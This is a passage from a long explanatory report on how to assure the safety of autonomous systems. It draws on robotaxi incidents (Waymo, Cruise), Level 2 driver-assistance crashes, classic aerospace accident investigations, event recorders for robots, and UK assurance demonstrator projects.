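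Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Much of that period was summer holiday, so the lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement. The later violations may have more than one cause, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the query is meant to identify the causes.

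### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company also concedes that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and that waiting cars added to the congestion.

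City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Video at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind stationary cars. Waymo's representative had told state regulators in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

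The cars were designed to handle a single dark traffic signal, and the confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts. The limit that failed applied to the whole fleet. In a safety argument about one car at a time, a short wait for advice would count as a cautious response, and it usually is. When hundreds of cars face the same problem at once, the waits become long and the cars block one another. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

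The stops also raise doubts about the minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the standard definition of the term needs a minimum requirement. He would class a car as Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. His argument is persuasive because Level 4 safety is not supposed to depend on a person answering in time. Waymo's crash statistics include any collision with a stopped robotaxi, but they do not record when one delays a fire engine.

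Waymo changed its software so that its cars receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions more decisively. It also paused the service during the outage and told the cars to pull over and park. The software change should reduce requests in the next power cut, but it would not help in a different event that stops many cars at once, such as an earthquake or a failure of the mobile network.

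### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit reached floodwater it could not safely cross. Its sensors detected the water and it slowed down, but it kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for potentially impassable water on faster roads.

The system detected the flood but responded wrongly, whereas the usual worry is that a system will fail to detect unfamiliar input. The recall covers software going back to March 2022. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, before one flood led to the recall, but miles driven in dry weather provide hardly any evidence about floods.

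As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank the operational design domain. From the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. Such a restriction takes effect within hours and needs no new driving software. But it works only as well as the forecasts and maps, and a burst water main could flood a road in dry weather. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

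### Entering a new city

Waymo says on its safety page that it approves each software release under a safety framework and argues in a safety case that the risk is acceptable. The crash record serves as a check after release. The page describes these processes in general terms and does not give the evidence for entering any particular city, but it does report the crash record from cities where the cars have operated.

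| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury rate varies less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its highest rate is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 3.4 times for the benchmark. The percentage reductions therefore reflect the local benchmark as much as Waymo's driving. Los Angeles has the smallest reduction partly because its benchmark is fairly low and partly because Waymo's injury rate is highest there.

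In June 2026 Waymo presented Atlanta as proof that its performance carries over to a city with different road layouts and traffic patterns. The evidence is good for injury crashes in general. Atlanta's rate is based on only seven crashes, so the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, but even the top of that range is far below the human drivers' rate of 6.44. Atlanta's record on serious injuries is almost uninformative. There were no such crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, which is strong evidence because human drivers would have had ten there.

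IIHS found a less favourable result in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The sample was small because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, and the later injury figures are much better. An operator can prove little about safety in its first months. If human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet as safe as Waymo's would need about 3 million miles to show a clear improvement. If they have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would need about 15 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The decision to enter a city therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as simulation, supervised driving on local streets and a check of what differs from earlier cities.

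Waymo's comparison also cannot show how its cars will perform in snow because, as the company points out, none of the cities included has appreciable snowfall. The benchmark excludes freeways, which are another new setting for the cars. According to *Data*, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal records listed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix.

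### What remote assistants do

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so the nearest equivalent to a handover is when the car sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant can give advice, suggest a manoeuvre or call for help, but does not steer. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an assistant called the emergency services after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked before hitting the child, who had run out between queuing cars and had minor injuries.

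A wrong answer from a remote assistant can make a safe situation dangerous. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes one of the Austin violations after the recall. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, some before the answer came, so the assistant may have seen traffic moving normally.

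The car had acted correctly until a person intervened. In a safer design, "Yes" could keep the car where it was, while "No" would require a second opinion or a further check of the camera images, because a wrong "No" puts children at risk and a wrong "Yes" only causes a delay. The extra checks would increase the workload, and during a power cut they would have to be staffed or switched off.

Waymo reports that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. Its safety page does not give the number of cars per assistant, how often cars request help, or how often the answers are wrong. The number of cars per assistant would reveal little about workload by itself, since an assistant might cope more easily with 50 cars that rarely request help than with 10 that request it constantly.

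In the fire-alarm example the calls all came at once, but a surge can overwhelm a team even when calls are spread out. Suppose 50 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 6,000 an hour. If a power cut raises demand to 8,000 an hour, a third above capacity, the backlog grows by 2,000 every hour, and after one hour a new request waits 20 minutes. The actual delay could be longer because waiting cars get in the way of others, which then need help too. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, and points out that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first.

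During the surge in San Francisco, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. City responders moved many of the cars themselves. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised at the hearing and agreed that the city's emergency services were doing too much of this work. An operator's safety case therefore needs evidence about the hotline and the recovery crews as well as the cars, preferably from a drill in which hundreds of cars send requests for help at once.

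### Disengagement counts

Before companies testing self-driving cars published crash rates, journalists often ranked them by disengagements, which are the times the automation switched off because of a failure or the test driver took over for safety. California has required these companies to report their disengagements. The counts are weak evidence of safety, even though they seem to measure how often a car needs a person.

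The number of disengagements a company reports depends heavily on its instructions to test drivers. Suppose two companies have identical cars that need help once in 10,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and they do so ten times in that distance. The other tells its drivers to wait until they are sure the car needs help. The first company reports ten times as many disengagements, although its testing is probably safer. Companies also choose where to test, so a company can improve its rate by driving more miles on quiet suburban roads, which present far fewer difficult moments per mile than the centre of San Francisco.

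The disengagement counts also come from testing, not from driverless commercial service. When a driverless car waits several minutes at a dark traffic signal for a remote answer, it has no driver to disengage it, so the delay is not counted. Even in a test, a car that drives past a school bus without hesitating adds to the count only if the driver notices in time. A company can learn a great deal from its own disengagements by replaying each one in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed, but an outsider who has only the totals cannot.

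## Accident investigations

Accident investigators study one event at a time, because totals of crashes and disengagements seldom show why a machine failed. They combine every recording of the event into a timeline, often accurate to a fraction of a second, and try to reproduce the failure in a simulator or on an identical machine. If the failure recurs under the same conditions and disappears when they change one of them, they have strong evidence of the mechanism.

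Investigators cannot tell from one accident how often the mechanism behind it operates. The X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967 was making its 65th flight. At 95% confidence, one crash in 65 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 2,500 to one in 12. Investigators also tend to choose accidents in which somebody died. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the road-safety regulator NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's driving automation in the past decade. Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving its Level 2 system in only four and a half years, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB. The 46 investigated crashes are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

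### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The third X-15 had an adaptive controller that raised its own gain in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect, and lowered it in dense air. Engineers knew the controller tended to oscillate when the gain was at or near its maximum. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to about 260,000 feet to run a full schedule of experiments.

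Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after the X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft, the motor of an experimental wingtip probe began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on and the nose slowly drifted to one side. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a second mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he later seems to have responded to it as if it were in the normal mode. The control room received erratic data, and one controller reported that the pilot had a control problem, but Adams kept hearing that he was in good shape. Just under three minutes after the arcing started, he reported a spin.

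The aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. At that rate, a swing of 30 degrees takes more than a second, so each correction arrives late and can make the oscillation worse, as in Rohrs's counterexample. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died.

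Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control, but he forgot under an extremely high workload. Adaptation and handover therefore both contributed to the loss. The sequence began with a small problem of reuse across domains. The probe had never operated on a high-altitude flight, and managers did not require environmental tests for equipment they did not consider critical to flight.

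Nobody in 1967 had the theory that explains why such controllers fail, but engineers could have addressed the known oscillation by capping the gain or adding an automatic cut-out. Testing the probe in a low-pressure chamber would probably have revealed the arcing. Barshi and colleagues also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the control room had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

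Investigators can disagree about the cause of an accident even when they have the same recordings. The original board speculated that Adams was prone to disorientation, and Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. NASA had reopened the case because no other aerospace accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). A single case is a good reason to limit an adaptive controller's gain, but it can't show whether adaptive controllers are more dangerous than fixed ones.

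### Ariane 501

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, describes how code that had worked for years on Ariane 4 caused Ariane 5's first flight to fail on 4 June 1996. Ariane 5 had two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, which measured its attitude and movement. Each ran a routine to align its sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let this routine continue for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but they kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

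The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the number grew in proportion, a hypothetical peak of 10,000 on Ariane 4 would become 50,000 on Ariane 5. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

The specification required a guidance unit to shut down after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

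Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over. Here both units had the same design error, and neither could restart in flight, since a unit cannot easily recalculate the rocket's attitude after a shutdown. Shutting down, which was supposed to be safe, therefore made the cross-domain problem fatal. Lions's board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimates. A bad estimate can also mislead a flight computer, but it would almost certainly have been better than the diagnostic data the units sent.

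The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but nobody appears to have checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the guidance units' specification.

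Engineers could have caught the fault with an ordinary ground test of the time, by feeding simulated accelerations for Ariane 5's flight into a real guidance unit. They had planned to include the units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they regarded the units as already fully qualified. After the accident, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

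### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The aircraft's computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and changed the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

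The aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally less than a minute after the handover. The crew never identified the stall, even though they had four minutes, which would be a very long time budget in a car. The takeover experiments with cars mostly measure how quickly people act. This pilot acted within seconds but misunderstood what the aircraft was doing.

Poor explanations made the handover harder. The computers had identified that the measured speeds disagreed, but the BEA found that the crew received no clear cockpit message about it. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then treated the wing-angle readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

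Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so we cannot tell from this accident how often such a handover ends badly. But there was already reason to doubt the safety argument. Certification had relied on crews recognising the problem and following a set procedure, and in several of the earlier events they had not followed it. Airbus or the airline could have tested this assumption by surprising ordinary crews with the fault in a simulator. The pilots of flight 447 had not practised the procedure, or manual flying, at high altitude. Air France had started replacing that model of probe only days before the accident.

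### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a test operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

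The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise cause needless emergency stops. It did not warn the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared without the delay would have slowed the car from about 40 miles an hour to between 10 and 20 by the time of impact, depending on how quickly the brakes engaged. Uber had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

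The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking away from the road. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its poor supervision of operators, who worked alone after the company removed the second person from its cars. The safety argument had two weak parts, each relying on the other. Uber tolerated software with poorly understood limits because a person was watching, but that person had to watch for long periods with almost no help from the software.

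Engineers could have exposed the first weakness on a test track by moving a dummy and a bicycle across a dark road. An alert at the moment of detection would have given the operator 5.6 seconds, which was enough for most people in the simulator experiments. However, alerting her to every object the car could not classify would probably have produced so many false alarms that she ignored them.

### A pull-over manoeuvre in San Francisco

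On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's logs. Their report of January 2024 lacks the independence of an official inquiry, but it explains the mechanism in detail. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It treated the crash as minor and tried to reach a minimal risk condition by leaving the traffic lane. A side camera had part of the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track her reliably.

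Clearing the lane is usually sensible after a minor crash, because another vehicle could hit a stationary car, and a stationary car can block an ambulance. If somebody is under the car, moving is far more dangerous than waiting. The car therefore had to locate the woman before it could choose a safe state, and she was particularly hard to detect once she was underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

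Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary in such cases. It estimated that without the change, a similar event could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet has about a 61% chance of driving 5 million miles without one, so road testing could easily miss the fault. Engineers could have found it through a hazard analysis that considered each kind of collision and where the person might be afterwards, then tested the manoeuvre with a dummy under the car.

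The change makes cars block lanes more often, which caused other problems during the San Francisco power cut. A car could wait and ask a remote assistant whether anyone is underneath it, but the assistant would need a camera view of that area and would have to answer quickly.

### The BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, though they must still watch the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using it ran into stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The first car was travelling at 74.7 miles an hour in a 70 zone in San Antonio on 24 February, and the second at 72.4 miles an hour through roadworks with a limit of 45 in Philadelphia on 3 March. The NTSB found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

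Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles unless its sensors have already detected them moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Yet hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 miles an hour. Between those speeds, only automatic emergency braking and the driver could prevent a collision with a stopped car, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking to activate in such conditions. The owner's manual did not mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit.

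The car in the San Antonio crash had a camera on the steering column that triggered an alert when the driver looked away from the road for 5 seconds without a break. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times for a total of 4 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road restarted the timer. Over the last 30 seconds, he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds and received two alerts. For its top safety ratings, Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, now requires a warning when a driver looks away for 10 seconds in any 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. Under that rule, the driver would probably have received another warning.

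In Philadelphia, the driver was facing forward and holding an object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put a phone in the same position in an identical car and asked someone to look at it. Every time, the camera system classified him as looking at the windscreen. It could not detect anything between the wheel and the windscreen.

These crashes involved both a limit on the system's behaviour and a failed handover, in which the car did not prompt the driver to take control. Ford already knew about the limit on stationary vehicles and could have tried the phone test before selling the car. The insurers' institute IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, but neither tests how adaptive cruise control responds to stationary vehicles.

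Ford pointed out that the NTSB found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which is of the design. The NTSB wants Ford to keep emergency braking switched on during BlueCruise use, restrict speeding, and make the camera system count short glances. David Shepardson reports that NHTSA has three pending investigations into BlueCruise.

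The two crashes do not show how much BlueCruise itself increases risk. The Philadelphia driver was speeding and impaired by alcohol, and the NTSB describes several factors that may have interacted. Drivers also hit stopped cars at night without automation. To estimate BlueCruise's effect, researchers would need crash rates with and without it on similar roads.

### What the recorders missed

Investigators had very different records to work from.

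| Accident | Main records | Missing or hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| X-15 | Radar and radioed flight data | Clean data during the electrical disturbance |
| Ariane 501 | Radioed flight data and the guidance units' memory | Radioed details of the second unit's failure |
| Air France 447 | Flight and voice recorders | The speed on the display of the pilot at the controls |
| Tempe | Uber's logs and a video of the operator | A way to interpret the logs without Uber |
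| San Francisco | Cruise's video and logs | A prompt, full account to regulators |
| San Antonio | 5 seconds of gaze data and partial remote data | Any crash record from the BlueCruise module |
| Philadelphia | 2 seconds of BlueCruise data and blurred images | The earlier movements of the car ahead |

A recorder has to survive the accident, and investigators have to find it. Search teams took almost two years to recover Air France 447's recorders from the seabed. Ariane's debris fell over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. The rocket's radio link could transmit failure details only from whichever guidance unit stopped first, so investigators had to recover the other unit and read its memory. Lions's board recommended sending more data by radio, which would make recovery less essential. According to Popular Science, the X-15 board similarly recommended a heading display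 in the control room for use during flights. Controllers had been reassuring Adams about his heading while the nose drifted.

The Ford recorders stored too little data. In Philadelphia, the car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the crash. The Ford's recorder held only 2 seconds of data, in which the Ford travelled about 65 metres, so investigators could not establish whether the car ahead had hidden the stopped vehicles until it was too late. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing afterwards. The data sent to Ford over the mobile network also left out the last five and a half minutes of BlueCruise's operation.

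Access to the recorded data was another difficulty. Ford had to help investigators retrieve the data, and it needed a special tool from a supplier to read the gaze records. Without that help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Even a complete recording is of little use to a regulator if the operator decides who can study it. In the San Francisco case, Cruise had video of the whole event, but its first report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Cruise staff also played the video for regulators without pointing out the dragging, and the internet connection was poor in some of the meetings. The company later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

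Poor recording also affects estimates of how often crashes happen. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes reported to NHTSA, and 83% of its reports came from data transmitted by its cars. Ford submitted only 35 reports in four and a half years. The NTSB concludes that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes. A regulator who ranked manufacturers by these counts could therefore penalise the one that detects its crashes best. The NTSB wants new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes, and to record whether the automation was available and engaged, which alerts the driver received and which components had faults. European law already requires some of this recording.

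A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows that even simple data can be useful. A Tesla hit a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. Condon reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard. The pedal data do not show why he pressed it. A driver who hits the wrong pedal while trying to take over would produce the same data as one who means to speed up, so investigators would also need a video of the driver's feet or a record of the car's alerts.

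### Event recorders for robots

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and the robot's internal state, including its decisions and, where possible, the reasons for them. They and their colleagues later drafted an open standard for these recorders in social robots, and suggested staging mock accidents to test whether investigators could determine the cause from the records. Such a trial would be a good test of any recorder, because engineers rarely know in advance which data investigators will need.

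Storage would not be a serious obstacle for the hospital robot. Suppose, for illustration, that it records 1,000 numbers ten times a second, at 4 bytes each, and video from two cameras at 4 megabits a second each. An eight-hour shift would produce about 1.2 gigabytes of numbers and 29 gigabytes of video, so a one-terabyte drive would hold about 33 shifts. Continuous recording would also avoid the risk that a trigger fails to activate, as the BlueCruise module's may have done in San Antonio.

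But the video would show patients, some of them undressed or confused, so the hospital would need a strong reason to keep it for 33 shifts. It could keep the numbers for a month and overwrite most of the video each day, unless someone reports an incident. However, a patient bumped by a robot may not complain of a sore hip until two days later, when the video may already have been overwritten. Lower-resolution video would protect privacy better, but investigators could lose detail, as the blurred images from Philadelphia show.

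The recorder should have its own battery and store the raw scanner readings as well as the obstacles that the software identified. If it stored only the obstacles, an investigator could not tell whether the scanner had missed the patient on crutches or the software had misinterpreted good readings. Each record also needs the software version, since an update the night before may have changed the robot's behaviour. The hospital should be able to read the data without the supplier's help, and could keep a sealed copy with someone outside both organisations.

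Engineers could then investigate near misses in the same detail as injuries. The patient on crutches was unhurt, so a system that saved data only after a collision would have kept no data from the half-second when the detector lost track of them.

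## Trial projects and workshops with regulators

The hospital's engineers can learn a great deal from near misses, but only once the robot is on the ward. Before approving it, the hospital would want to know whether anyone has built a convincing safety argument for a similar machine, and what a regulator would ask about it. The York programme funded trial projects, called demonstrators, to work on the barriers in its 2018 list. Researchers have also held workshops, some with regulators. Trial projects can show that a method is workable, and workshops can show what worries the experts, but machines don't run for long enough in either to show how often they hurt people.

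### ALMI: a home-care robot that adapts

In ALMI, engineers adapted TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, to help older people at home. The project had £235,000 in funding, according to PAL Robotics, the robot's maker. According to the project description, *ALMI*, the robot was meant to give long-term help, through speech and physical tasks, to people with mild cognitive and motor impairments. The team defined the application with Fundació ACE, a dementia-care provider, and surveyed medical staff, carers and potential users about what they would need from the robot.

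A home-care robot has to adapt because homes and the people in them change. One way to control this is to check each new plan against a mathematical model before the robot carries it out. Suppose somebody leaves the hob on. In this illustration, a spoken reminder works 90% of the time, and if it fails, going to the kitchen and pointing works 80% of the time. Together they succeed in 98% of cases, which meets a requirement of 95%. If the person's hearing gets worse and speech works only 60% of the time, the figure drops to 92%, and the robot has to choose another plan, such as calling a carer. The check depends on up-to-date estimates, which are hard to obtain for someone whose memory is declining.

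In their 2025 review of the York projects, Preston and colleagues write that ALMI demonstrated how the robot, sensors in the home, verification and adaptation could work together. However, their table repeats each project's own description in the past tense, and the paper *ALMI* has almost the same sentence in the future tense. The table is therefore better evidence of what the team intended than of what it achieved.

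Even a fully successful demonstration would not establish long-term safety. To show at 95% confidence that serious injuries happen less than once in 1,000 days of use, the robots would need to run for about 3,000 days without any, or 300 days in each of ten homes.

### BO-AUT: how far a ship may stray

BO-AUT (Boundaries of Autonomy) dealt with autonomous ships that leave their planned paths. Its partners were the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Carmenta, Undheim Systems and Vindö Marin, according to KTH's *Assuring autonomous ships can operate as safely as manned ships*, which emphasises the role of operators on shore.

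An example with invented figures shows why the limit is hard to set. A ship travelling at 10 knots (5.1 metres a second) drifts 10 degrees off course towards rocks 300 metres to the side of its planned path. It moves sideways at about 0.9 metres a second and covers another 120 metres sideways while it turns back, so the turn must begin before the ship is 180 metres off its path. If an alarm sounds when the ship is 50 metres off its path, the operator has about 145 seconds to understand the problem and act. A current of half a metre a second towards the rocks cuts this to about 93 seconds, even if the ship still needs only 120 metres to turn back.

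The same alarm distance can therefore leave very different amounts of time, so engineers would do better to base the alarm on the time remaining. They also have to allow for useful deviations. A ship that leaves its path to avoid a fishing boat is behaving correctly, and an automatic return to the path could cause a collision. Preston and colleagues report the aim of BO-AUT too, but no measured result.

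### ASSIST: ambulance software from Copenhagen

According to the Health Research Authority's *ASSIST*, people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital need resuscitation within 3 to 5 minutes, but call takers fail to recognise at least a quarter of these arrests. The Danish company Corti makes software that monitors emergency calls and alerts the call taker when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. Copenhagen's emergency service had piloted the software, and the ASSIST team planned to adapt it for the Welsh Ambulance Service.

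Research from Copenhagen shows why the team needed to study more than the software. In 2019 Stig Blomberg and colleagues found that the software recognised 84% of the cardiac arrests in recorded calls, compared with 73% for the call takers. In 2021 they reported a randomised trial in which only some call takers saw the alerts. Among the flagged calls that proved to be cardiac arrests, call takers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one. The true effect could range from slight harm to an improvement of about 7 percentage points. Only one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest, which may have led call takers to discount the alerts.

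The ASSIST team reviewed safety reports, examined data and coding, and interviewed call takers. They organised their findings using SEIPS, a model that divides a workplace into people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical surroundings and external environment. This approach can expose problems that a test of the software would miss. For example, an alert might arrive while the call taker is typing an address, or contradict a script they have to follow. The team used the results to write safety requirements for the whole service and recommendations for using the software.

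It is less clear how far the adaptation got. Preston and colleagues write that the team adapted the software, but this too was a plan, though written in the past tense. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team had started a safety case and would then adapt and test the software. According to another University of York page, the Welsh service has not yet deployed the software, and the understanding gained is the more important result.

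That understanding is useful because the Welsh service now knows what evidence to ask for. But it isn't evidence that the software recognises cardiac arrests in Welsh calls, where the accents, languages and call takers' questions may all differ from those in Copenhagen.

### SAX: explanations for driving

The SAX team, led from the University of Oxford, studied what users, developers and regulators need from explanations of on-road and off-road driving. They then used these requirements to develop algorithms that generate causal explanations.

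In 2021 Daniel Omeiza and colleagues at Oxford described a way to generate explanations from decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether the traffic light is red and whether someone is on the crossing. The tests that led to the answer provide the explanation. To answer "why didn't you go?", the software can find the nearest branch that ends in "go" and report which test would have needed a different result.

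They also asked people to judge explanations of several driving scenarios. The type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. Explanations that gave a cause and contrasted what the car did with what it might have done seemed the most useful for holding somebody to account.

These findings help a designer decide which explanations to offer, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful to how the system makes decisions. If engineers train a decision tree to imitate a large neural network, the tree may reach the same decisions for different reasons. The engineers would need to test the tree's reasons by changing the scene, as researchers have done with written reasons from driving models.

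### SafeSCAD: predicting a driver's takeover

The SafeSCAD team worked on cars that share control with a driver. It developed a neural network, DeepTake, to predict how a driver busy with another task would respond to a takeover request. Its inputs include data from the vehicle, body measurements such as eye movements and heart rate, and the driver's answers to questionnaires.

In 2021, Erfan Pakdamanian and colleagues reported results for DeepTake, a neural network, using data from about 20 people in a driving simulator. DeepTake was 96% accurate in predicting whether the driver would take over, 93% accurate for takeover time and 83% accurate for the quality of the driving afterwards. It predicted takeover time only as a band, from fast to slow, and not in seconds.

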